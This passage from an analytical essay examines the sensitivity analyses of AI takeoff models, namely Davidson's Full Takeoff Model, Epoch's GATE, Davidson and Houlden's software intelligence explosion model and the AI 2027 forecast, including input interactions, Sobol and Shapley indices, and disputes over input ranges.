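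Sergei Kucherenko and colleagues proposed a way to estimate both indices when inputs are dependent. The analyst draws new values from their conditional distribution instead of swapping values between matrices. For example, if the requirement is 10^28, the gap is drawn from the range that is plausible for that requirement. This takes about twice as many runs as the standard scheme, or 15,000 for seven inputs. An input's first-order index then includes effects of the other inputs that are correlated with it, while its total index counts only the output variance that remains when all the other inputs are known. If two inputs always move together, both have total indices of zero even if they strongly affect the output, so a low total index no longer justifies ignoring an input.

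Shapley effects divide the variance into shares that are never negative and always sum to 1. They are based on game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for splitting a team's winnings among its members. An input's Shapley effect is the share of the variance it removes if the inputs are learned one after another, averaged over every possible order. With two inputs, this is halfway between the input's first-order and total indices, so X₁ and X₂ in the example above get 0.5 each.

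The disadvantage is that an input can be credited with variance it doesn't cause. If Y depended only on X₁, a correlation of 0.5 between X₁ and X₂ would still give X₂ a Shapley effect of 0.125. Shapley effects also take many model runs to compute. Seven inputs have 126 subsets besides the empty and full sets, so a straightforward calculation with N = 1,000 takes 127,000 runs. It takes less computation to fit a fast statistical approximation to the existing runs and use that in place of the model.

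Two simpler approaches might be enough for the Full Takeoff Model. One is to treat the inputs that depend on one another, such as the compute requirement, the gap and the investment growth rates, as a single group. If the group is independent of the other inputs, ordinary Sobol indices can measure the group's influence, but not each member's. The other is to express the gap as a fraction of the largest gap the compute requirement allows. A modeller could then vary the fraction and the requirement independently without creating impossible combinations. The fraction's index would measure the influence of whatever uncertainty about the gap remains once the requirement is known.

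These methods measure how informative an input is, whereas the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked for the average causal effect of changing it. One-at-a-time sweeps starting from randomly chosen Monte Carlo runs would measure this effect directly. The inputs in each baseline would be realistically correlated, and the analyst could discard any step that fails Davidson's check against the AI of 2023.

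### Runs that do not finish by 2100

In 11% of the Monte Carlo runs, AI can't automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives the later percentiles of the AGI date only as "≥ 2100", and the percentiles of takeoff speed exclude these runs.

Leaving out the runs whose takeoff did not finish in time could bias the results in either direction. If all of them would have had very slow takeoffs, the median for the full set of runs would be about 3.5 years instead of 2.9, and the 80th percentile would be 12.5 instead of 7.6. The 90th percentile would be longer than any takeoff that finished in time. But some of the missing takeoffs may be fast, since a small gap both delays AGI and shortens takeoff. A run that reaches 20% automation in 2098 might need only two or three more years to finish.

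Of the runs, 90% reach the 20% milestone by 2088 but only 89% reach the 100% milestone by 2100, so at least about 1% stop in mid-takeoff. Those takeoffs last at least until 2100, which is partial information worth keeping. Other runs never reach the 20% milestone, so they have no takeoff to measure.

The simplest remedy is to run the simulation for longer, although forecasts of research spending in the 22nd century would be even more speculative. Another is to measure the rate of takeoff instead of its length. A three-year takeoff automates 27% of tasks a year, a 30-year takeoff automates 2.7%, and a run that stalls halfway has a rate near zero. Using the rate stops very slow takeoffs from dominating the variance, but very fast ones then dominate it.

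An analyst could also work in two stages, first finding which inputs determine whether AI reaches full automation by 2100, then finding which ones determine takeoff speed in the runs where it does. The second stage needs a method for dependent inputs even if the original draws were independent. A run with a high compute requirement reaches full automation by 2100 only if something else compensates, such as good returns to research or fast investment growth, so selecting those runs makes the inputs correlated. Using an output that exists in every run, such as the share of tasks AI can automate in 2040, avoids this selection, but that output depends on when takeoff starts as well as how fast it is.

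## GATE and the substitutability of human and machine labour

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment follows rules that Davidson set in advance. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) instead calculates how much the world would gain from spending on AI each year. Any input that changes the returns to AI therefore also changes investment in it.

### Three modules and a planner

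GATE's compute module turns money into effective compute through spending on chips, hardware research and software research. Better hardware improves only new chips, while better software improves the whole existing stock. The research equations resemble those in Davidson's model, but their input is money instead of researchers. Progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling, which for software is a 10,000-fold improvement by default.

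GATE's automation module calculates the share of tasks AI can do from the effective compute used in the largest training run. The share covers all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, whereas Davidson counts only cognitive tasks. About 10% of tasks are automated at the start. By default, the share begins to rise at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Any compute not used for training is used to run AI systems as "digital workers".

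The economy module combines digital workers, human workers and physical capital to produce the world's output. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and also divides compute between training AI and running it. The software searches for the plan that maximizes a typical household's welfare over 160 years, giving less weight to later welfare. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch, thought GATE showed how income from AI pays for more chip factories better than earlier takeoff models did.

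In the GATE documentation, Epoch AI sets the effective FLOP gap as a percentage of the distance between the largest training run at the start and the compute needed for full automation. This avoids impossible combinations of gap and requirement, but it means that a sweep over the requirement also changes the gap. The default of 55% gives a gap of 5.9 OOMs at a requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, but 4.0 OOMs at 10^33 and 8.4 at 10^41, the two ends of Epoch's range. Davidson's sweep held the gap fixed, so the swings from the two sweeps aren't comparable.

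### What Epoch varied

The paper contains illustrative runs but no systematic sensitivity analysis, and it encourages other researchers to run parameter sweeps. Visitors to the model's website can change inputs or load ready-made scenarios, such as one with parameters at their 5th or 95th percentiles.

Epoch's documentation names the inputs that matter most "in our experience with the model". These are the compute needed for full automation, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch gives no swings or indices to support this list but says it plans to release a sensitivity analysis. That analysis would first need to address the input ranges, because the paper and the documentation differ. For the maximum improvement in software, the paper's range is 50-fold to 10^8-fold and the documentation's is 100-fold to 10^12-fold. The wider range could give this input a much larger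 swing.

When Epoch announced *GATE*, it reported that automation would raise economic growth to between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. It also reported that the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions such as modest returns to research. Epoch called these results preliminary and said it was still working out how robust they were. The announcement doesn't give the conservative values, so readers can't tell how much Epoch changed the inputs or whether it changed several together.

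Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, come closest to a robustness test. With the default inputs, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, at 50–70% automation. They then made three changes at once:

- The planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ten.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
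- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

Growth was then 12% a year at 40% automation, and it still became explosive around full automation. Making several unfavourable changes together tests robustness better than a one-at-a-time sweep does. But the technical inputs stayed at their defaults. The investors' doubts delayed spending, but they proved wrong because AI still automated every task.

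Potlogea and Ho also say that much tighter bottlenecks between tasks typically don't prevent a large acceleration, but they don't report the values they tried. They consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, which is a reason for caution about any sensitivity analysis that uses the default inputs as its baseline.

Potlogea and Ho's results for investment may contain an interaction. By default, the planner spends 24% of world output on AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. Making the planner underestimate the returns to research barely changes this, but adding the investors' doubts reduces it to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho don't report a run with the doubts alone. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* puts investment at over a fifth of output with uncertainty about how much AI can automate. If that figure comes from similar settings, the two changes together reduce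 investment by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### How chosen investment creates interactions

An invented example shows why such interactions arise. Suppose research progress equals research efficiency times the square root of investment. The planner gains a fixed value per unit of progress and pays for the investment, so the best amount to invest is (value × efficiency / 2)². The last three columns show the resulting progress.

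| Value of progress | Research efficiency | Investment fixed at 0.25 | Investment chosen freely | Investment chosen, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

When investment is fixed, the value of progress has no effect. When the planner chooses investment freely, doubling the value adds 0.5 to progress at low efficiency and 2 at high efficiency. Taking logarithms would remove this interaction, since progress doubles in both cases. It wouldn't remove the interaction in the last column, where doubling the value doubles progress at low efficiency but has no effect at high efficiency, because investment has already reached its limit.

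In GATE, the household's dislike of cutting present consumption acts as a softer limit. An optimal plan has to satisfy the Ramsey rule, a standard result in growth theory:

required return = discount rate + η × growth of consumption per person

The parameter η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. GATE's default discount rate is 5%, and η can range from 1 to 6. If consumption grows by 3% a year, raising η from 1 to 6 increases the required return on investment from 8% to 23%. If consumption grows by 20% a year, the same change increases it from 25% to 125%. η therefore matters much more when the technical inputs produce fast growth.

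The cost of expanding chip production also interacts with the technical inputs. With the default settings, supply bottlenecks make a 50% increase in the chip stock within one year 3.75 times as expensive, and a doubling 10 times as expensive. An exponent controls how steeply these costs rise. Increasing it from 3 to 5, the full range in the paper, multiplies the cost of the smaller expansion by 2.7 and the larger by 5.6. The exponent therefore matters most when other inputs, such as a low compute requirement, give the planner reason to add chips quickly.

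The planner's choices can also weaken an input's effect. If hardware research becomes less productive, for example, the planner can move money into software.

In a one-at-a-time sweep of GATE, investment would adjust in every run, so each swing would combine an input's direct effect with the effect of the change in investment. A modeller could separate the two effects by changing the input but keeping the baseline run's investment plan. GATE's code already does something similar when the planner underestimates the returns to research. It finds the best plan under the mistaken returns, then simulates that plan with the true ones.

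A global analysis would be more difficult. GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and some of its optional features make the simulation unstable. In earlier documentation, Epoch AI warns that the search for the best plan can go wrong and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results jump. In Morris screening, such errors would appear as large, variable elementary effects, which an analyst could mistake for interactions. Repeating some runs from different initial plans would show how much of the variation comes from the search. With 40 inputs, Morris screening from 20 starting points would take 820 runs, compared with 42,000 for Sobol indices with N = 1,000.

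### The two sides of 1

Growth-based models often depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much output rises when machine labour increases and human labour stays the same, using the CES function from the first section with equal weights on the two kinds of labour.

| σ | 1,000 times more machine labour | 1,000,000 times more | No limit on machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|
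| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 17-fold | 88-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | no ceiling |
| 1.1 | 54-fold | 7,700-fold | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266-fold | 250,000-fold | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between human and machine labour is below 1, human labour becomes the bottleneck and workers receive a growing share of income. If it is above 1, machines can replace workers, and the share of income going to machines approaches 100%. If it is exactly 1, the shares stay constant.

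The ceiling disappears abruptly when σ reaches 1, but output changes smoothly with σ for any finite amount of machine labour. With 1,000 times more machine labour, output at σ = 0.9 and output at σ = 1.1 differ by a factor of about three. Crossing 1 therefore matters most for long-run questions, such as whether growth can accelerate without limit. When σ is below 1, it is more useful to ask how far progress gets before the bottleneck takes hold. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch says that this depends crucially on how strongly the inputs to AI research complement each other, and that it knows of no good estimate.

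The elasticity of substitution at which AI's effect on workers reverses differs between models. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, cheaper AI leads firms to replace workers when σ is above 1 and raises demand for labour when σ is below 1. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of AI on wages reverses at ρ = 1 − α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital. With GATE's default α of 0.35, this is an elasticity of about 2.9, so a sweep that only just crosses 1 would miss the reversal. The elasticity and α also interact, because the reversal point depends on α.

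In GATE, digital workers are perfect substitutes for people within any task that AI can do. Substitution between tasks is imperfect. The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to σ = 0.61, and the permitted range of ρ, from −5 to −0.2, corresponds to σ from 0.17 to 0.83. Epoch based the default on economy-wide estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, the highest of which is slightly above the permitted range. It excluded values of σ of 1 and above because it wanted to model bottlenecks.

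Restricting the elasticity to values below 1 does little to undermine Epoch's conclusion about growth. An elasticity above 1 would weaken the bottlenecks and make growth even faster, so counterexamples are more likely at the bottom of the range, where Potlogea and Ho report no figures. The restriction is a more serious problem when asking whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

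### Compute and researchers

That question depends on a different elasticity, between research compute and research labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute and fewer staff as compute gets cheaper, and the shift will be larger if one can easily replace the other. In their basic equation, σ is the percentage rise in research compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They took wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. This equation gave their estimate of 2.58.

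The alternative equation assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grew, each experiment took more compute, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even though the price of a single computation fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that staff were a poor replacement for experiments. This pattern leads to the second estimate, −0.10.

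Using the larger of the two reported kinds of standard error, a range of two standard errors on either side runs from roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and from −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. Neither range includes 1, so the choice of equation determines which side of 1 the estimate falls on. More of the same data probably wouldn't show which side is correct.

The second equation depends most on research compute, for which the data are weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant, because that number is research compute divided by training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

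The algebra supports their warning, because training compute appears on both sides of the second regression and cancels out. The regression then tests only whether companies had fewer employees when wages were relatively high, for a given amount of training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore contains no information about how the number of experiments responded to prices.

The first equation has better data, but adding training compute to the regression moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, when it shouldn't have changed if the equation were correct. This is some evidence against the equation, although the assumed ratio of a third makes the test less reliable too.

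### Sweeps that stay on one side

In Whitfill and Wu's model, explosive software progress requires returns to research, r, above 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is compute's share of research costs, so r must exceed 2 if compute makes up half of those costs. If σ is below 1 and ideas keep getting harder to find, explosive progress is impossible.

The table shows whether software progress becomes explosive when γ is one half.

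| σ | r = 0.8 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |

Suppose a modeller starts from σ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, then separately varies σ over GATE's range of 0.17 to 0.83 and r from 0.8 to 3. No run produces an explosion, so neither input appears to matter. If the modeller extends the range of σ to 2, an explosion occurs, and the modeller correctly concludes that σ matters. But r still appears to have no effect, because it changes only while σ is 0.5. The same thing happens in the earlier example of an explosion with two necessary conditions.

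GATE can't be used for this test, even with a wider range for ρ. Its research equations take money as input and don't distinguish compute from labour, so they have no equivalent of Whitfill and Wu's σ. Potlogea and Ho say a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, isn't possible in GATE.

In a model with this elasticity, a global analysis should sample values on both sides of 1. The proportion of draws above 1 then largely determines the result. If an explosion requires both r and σ to exceed 1, the two inputs are independent, and r exceeds 1 in 60% of draws, then explosions occur in 30% of runs when half the draws of σ are above 1, but in only 12% when a fifth are. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates don't show which proportion is right, so reporting results separately for σ above and below 1 would be clearer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which presents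 an earlier model of research, assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between compute and scientists. It checks this assumption by estimating the elasticity from 10,000 random resamples of the data for each main version of the model.

All these approaches treat σ as constant during a run. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, calls its fixed ρ a significant limitation and thinks many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. For example, AI might first do routine tasks that make experienced staff more productive, then later replace or supervise them. The elasticity could then start below 1 and finish above it. Even a global analysis would miss this shift if it used a single value of σ for each run. To capture it, the modeller would have to vary the starting value, the final value and the speed of the change as separate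 inputs.

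## The software intelligence explosion model of Davidson and Houlden

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a software intelligence explosion, which GATE can't simulate. The model leaves out the hardware research, investment and partial automation in Davidson's 2023 model and starts when AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

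The model calculates how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, fit into one calendar year. It doesn't produce a takeoff speed because it has no second milestone. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Because the model holds computing power fixed, fitting three years of AI progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

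### The rule for each doubling

The model uses the Jones equation from the first section, with research input that combines AI labour and computing power for experiments. AI labour grows in proportion to software. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is always 1, so no run tests a stricter compute bottleneck. The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

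next r = current r − r₀/N

r₀ is the starting value of r, the returns to research, and N is the number of doublings before software reaches its limits. The input p measures how well extra parallel labour speeds up research, so doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. Davidson and Houlden have already reduced r to allow for fixed compute, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. The second line makes r fall steadily to zero, which it reaches when software reaches its limits.

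The Monte Carlo analysis draws four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance has a uniform distribution, and the other inputs have log-uniform distributions. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before full automation, so with a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

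### Where the ranges come from

Davidson and Houlden compare four estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers' answers imply a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked about it directly and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about its sources separately. A calculation based on how much researchers would slow down with less compute gives 21-fold, and the model's own equation gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than all four estimates, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easier improvements.

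Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of r from 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for computer vision. They double it because better training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 to reflect a slower estimate of progress at a fixed level of performance, and to 1.2 to account for the expected decline in returns by 2030. Their range extends a factor of three in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts about 58% of draws above 1.

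The estimate of the distance to the limits relies most on guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI to automate AI research will need 2 to 6 OOMs more training compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list seven ways to learn more efficiently than a brain, such as better data (3 to 300 times) and better coordination between copies (3 to 10 times). Multiplying these gains gives a range of 4 to 14 OOMs. They lower the 14 to 10, partly to avoid counting the same gain twice, and add the first 2 to 6 OOMs to get a total distance of 6 to 16. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each OOM as a year of progress.

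Multiplying the high ends of all seven gains gives an extreme total, but Davidson and Houlden's reduced range of 4 to 10 OOMs, with an average of 7, may still be too low. If the gains were independent and log-uniform, their total would average 9 OOMs and exceed 10 in about a quarter of draws. The lower average is justified only if the gains overlap substantially.

### Headline results and sensitivity plots

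The table gives the share of Monte Carlo runs with each amount of progress.

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to one significant figure and conclude that an explosion will probably fit more than 3 years of progress into one year but is somewhat unlikely to fit more than 10. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

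They also test two variants. In one, developers use some of the software improvements to shorten training runs, which changes the results by no more than two percentage points. In the other, the speed-up grows gradually before full automation. Davidson found the gradual variant notably more aggressive after he adjusted the other inputs to suit the earlier start, but takeoff would have been slower with the inputs unchanged. The effect of this variant therefore depends on the other input values.

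The paper's sensitivity analysis consists of one-at-a-time plots of the path of software progress, for initial speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32, for r of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, and for distances of 7, 10.5 and 14 years. The plots for the speed-up cover its full Monte Carlo range, but those for r and distance leave out the extremes, so comparing the plots by eye exaggerates the relative importance of the speed-up. The paper has no such plot for p, which Davidson and Houlden call less important.

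A one-at-a-time sweep works well for the initial speed-up if the output is the time needed for a given amount of progress, because doubling the speed-up halves every doubling time, whatever the other inputs are. The effects of the returns to research and the distance to the limits do depend on the other inputs.

### How returns and distance interact

The interaction is easiest to see in a simplified version with constant r and p = 1. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. (The first section used 2^(1−r), which is the change per doubling of cumulative research instead of software.) If the first doubling takes one unit of time, n doublings take:

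total time = (1 − q^n) / (1 − q), where q = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, each doubling takes one unit of time and the total is n. The table compares limits that are 10 and 20 doublings away. The last two columns show the number of doublings completed within four units of time.

| r | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 20 | Completed by time 4, limit of 10 | Completed by time 4, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
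| 2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 2 | 2 |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, so the second ten doublings add only 3% to the time taken by the first ten. At r = 1 they double the total time, and at r = 0.5 they multiply it about a thousandfold. A modeller who varied the distance while holding r at 2 would conclude that it hardly affects how long the explosion lasts, while one who held r at 0.5 would find an enormous effect.

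The pattern reverses when the output is the amount of progress by a fixed date. A more distant limit doubles progress at r = 2, because software reaches either limit by that date. It has no effect at r = 1 or r = 0.5, because software doesn't get close to either limit. Davidson and Houlden's headline results measure progress by a fixed date, so in their model the distance to the limit should matter most when r is high.

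### What the full model changes

In the full model, r has a weaker effect on each doubling because p is well below 1. With p = 0.3 and constant r, 20 doublings take 1.4 times as long as 10 when r = 2, and 9 times as long when r = 0.5. The interaction is still large, but far less than a thousandfold.

The decline in r creates another interaction. Progress is fastest when r has fallen to 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the limit, which is a sixth for r₀ = 1.2 and almost three-quarters for r₀ = 3.6. The table shows how many times faster progress is at its peak than at the start, with p = 0.3.

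| Starting r | Limit 30 doublings away | Limit 60 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 3.6 | 11 | 104 |

Raising the limit from 30 to 60 doublings increases the peak speed by about 10% when r is at its median, but almost tenfold when r is at the top of its range. A one-at-a-time sweep that holds r at its median would show only the 10% increase.

All three inputs interact even on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of the peak speed-up is roughly p × N multiplied by a function of r₀. Doubling p has about the same effect on the peak as doubling the distance, and p has the wider proportional range (fourfold, compared with 2.7-fold). So p is no less important than the distance, at least for peak speed. However, the distance also limits the total amount of progress, while p does not.

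### Why ten years of progress in one is unlikely

In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forum post about the paper, Lukas Finnveden worked out where the headline figures come from. Finnveden reran the Monte Carlo analysis with one assumption changed at a time while the other inputs kept varying. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year was:

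| Version of the model | Chance |
|---|---|
| No limit on software | about 60% |
| r always starts at 3.6 | about 60% |
| r stays constant until software reaches the limit | 33% |
| Original model | 18% |

Ten years of progress therefore requires both that r is high enough for progress to accelerate and that the limit is far enough away. Each condition has a probability of about 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, close to the 33% in the third version. This is the same structure as the earlier example of an explosion with two necessary conditions, but with different probabilities.

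The drop from 33% to 18% comes from assuming that r declines steadily towards the limit. No input controls the shape of that decline, so a Sobol analysis of the four inputs would miss its effect. Davidson thinks the assumption may still be too favourable to an explosion. If r starts at 4, it stays above 1 in the model for three-quarters of the distance to the limit, but Davidson thinks there is a good chance it would fall below 1 after a few orders of magnitude.

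Whether three years of progress happen in one year depends mainly on r and the initial speed-up. If r stayed at exactly 1, the speed-up would have to exceed 6. Even the nearest limit in the range allows six years of progress, and the approach to the limit reduces the chance of that outcome by only 5–10%, according to Finnveden.

### The dispute over the ranges

One critic in the same discussion objected that the model is far more detailed than the knowledge behind its inputs. The paper estimates that fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient. The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The critic also worried that the paper's formal presentation would lead casual readers to overestimate the evidence. Another commenter argued that an informal guess is better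 when a process has complex interactions and inaccurate inputs.

Davidson said he had interviewed people about what gains were possible and how big they might be, then had others review the answers. He agreed that the range for the limits was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he argued that this wasn't a flaw in the model, because people are very uncertain about the limits and so should be very uncertain about the size of an explosion. He also pointed out that the model is only four lines of code, with no complicated interactions that could produce mysterious predictions.

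The worked example supports only part of that last argument. In a formula with two inputs, the same change in distance can add 3% to the time or multiply it a thousandfold, depending on r, so a short program can contain very strong interactions. Davidson is right that people can trace them. Finnveden explained the main results in a few paragraphs, which would be much harder to do for GATE. But readers who see only the headline probabilities and the one-at-a-time plots are unlikely to discover how heavily the effect of distance depends on r.

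The objection about narrow ranges matters much more for the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year than for the chance of at least three. Finnveden noticed that the high ends of the seven gains multiply to 14 OOMs, not the 12 in the original version of the paper. Davidson then reran the model with an upper bound of 16 OOMs above the brain instead of 10. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of at least ten rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

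The simplified version predicts this, since a more distant limit matters only if software would otherwise reach it. Finnveden's run without a limit suggests that, with the existing ranges for the other inputs, the chance of ten years of progress in one year would be at most about 60%, however distant the limit. "Probably more than three years" therefore holds under a much wider range for the limits, but "somewhat unlikely to be more than ten" may not.

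Davidson's view that the uncertainty is a fact about the world justifies a wide range of results, but not 18% in particular. That figure depends on where the ranges end, and Davidson himself considers one of those ranges too narrow. In response to the critic's worry about presentation, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of how big an explosion would be and added warnings about guesswork.

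### Sobol indices depend on the input distributions

A global analysis would measure the interaction between r and distance, but its results would depend on the same disputed ranges. Sobol indices depend on the probability distributions of a model's inputs as well as on the model itself, so changing the distributions can change the ranking of the inputs even if the equations and the possible input values stay the same.

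Return to the simplified version and suppose that r is either 0.5 or 2, while the limit is equally likely to be 10 or 20 doublings away. The output is the logarithm of the time needed to reach the limit. Only the probabilities of the two values of r differ between the rows:

| Chance that r is 0.5 | First-order index of r | First-order index of distance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
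| 50% | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The distance by itself explains 1% of the variance in the first row and 53% in the last, where it explains more than r does. The assumptions about the distance are the same in both rows, but it matters more in the last because r is usually 0.5 there, and the distance has a large effect at that value. A one-at-a-time sweep from a given baseline would produce the same swings in every row.

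Widening an input's range can also reduce its index. In a simplified version of the model, ten years of progress in one year requires a sufficiently high r, which has a probability of 0.6, and a limit more than ten years of progress away. With the paper's range of 6 to 16 years for the limit, the probability that it is far enough away is also 0.6. Davidson's rerun extends the range to 22 years, which raises that probability to 0.75 and lowers the limit's index.

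| Range of distance | Chance that both conditions hold | First-order index of r | First-order index of distance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–16 years | 36% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 6–22 years | 45% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The rise of 9 percentage points is close to the change in Davidson's rerun, although this version ignores the decline in r. The distance is now more uncertain, but it matters less to the yes-or-no question because more of its range is beyond the ten-year threshold. If the output were the number of years of progress, widening the range would probably make the distance matter more.

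The choice of range for the limits affects what is most useful to research. Davidson suggests that a week of reading and interviewing experts could substantially improve the estimate of the limits. Learning whether the limit is far enough away is as valuable as learning whether r is high enough under the original range, but only half as valuable under the wider one. The critics' objection would therefore strengthen the case for studying r, at least for a reader who mainly wants to know whether ten years of progress could fit into one.

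The indices also depend on which quantities the analyst treats as independent. Davidson and Houlden draw r and p separately because the best historical evidence is about r. For a given r, a high p then implies that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Drawing r and p separately avoids the problem with the parallelisation penalty in Davidson's 2023 sweep. If an analyst instead drew p and how quickly ideas get harder to find independently, r would rise with p, and the same equations would give different indices.

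Computing the indices would take little computing time, because with four inputs and N = 1,000 the matrix scheme needs 6,000 runs of a very short program. The number of years of progress in the fastest year is a convenient output because every run produces a value for it, unlike takeoff speed in the Full Takeoff Model. An analyst could also draw the distance from a very wide range, then weight the runs to match different people's distributions. The same runs would then provide first-order indices for both Davidson's range and a critic's, and show whether the two disagree about which input to study or only about how likely an explosion is.

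## The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model

The dispute over AI 2027 was mostly about equations, whereas critics of Davidson and Houlden argued mainly about input ranges. AI 2027 is a scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, that describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. The timelines forecast behind it estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company's programmers would be if they all matched the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

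The simpler of the forecast's two methods extrapolated time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that the AI can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, devised the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland set the horizon a superhuman coder would need at 10 years, and Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

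### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability of roughly 40% to exponential growth, where the doubling time stays constant. They gave about the same probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take:

time = T₀ × [1 − (1−α)^n] / α

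As the number of doublings n grows, the total time approaches T₀/α. The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months for T₀ and 10% for α, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast's equations and code. One objection was that the date at which this curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is now or on how capable a superhuman coder has to be. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a requirement of a trillion years, the curve would give a forecast of a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

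The table gives the number of months needed according to the formula, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and ignoring the extra speed-up the model adds for AI's help with research.

| Reduction per doubling (α) | 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 15 minutes to 10 years | 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | 206 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 81 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

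Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 months on the forecasters' superexponential curve, so titotal was right about the curve. However, the date is very sensitive to the curve's other two inputs. Doubling T₀ doubles every number in the table, and α determines how much the starting point and the requirement matter.

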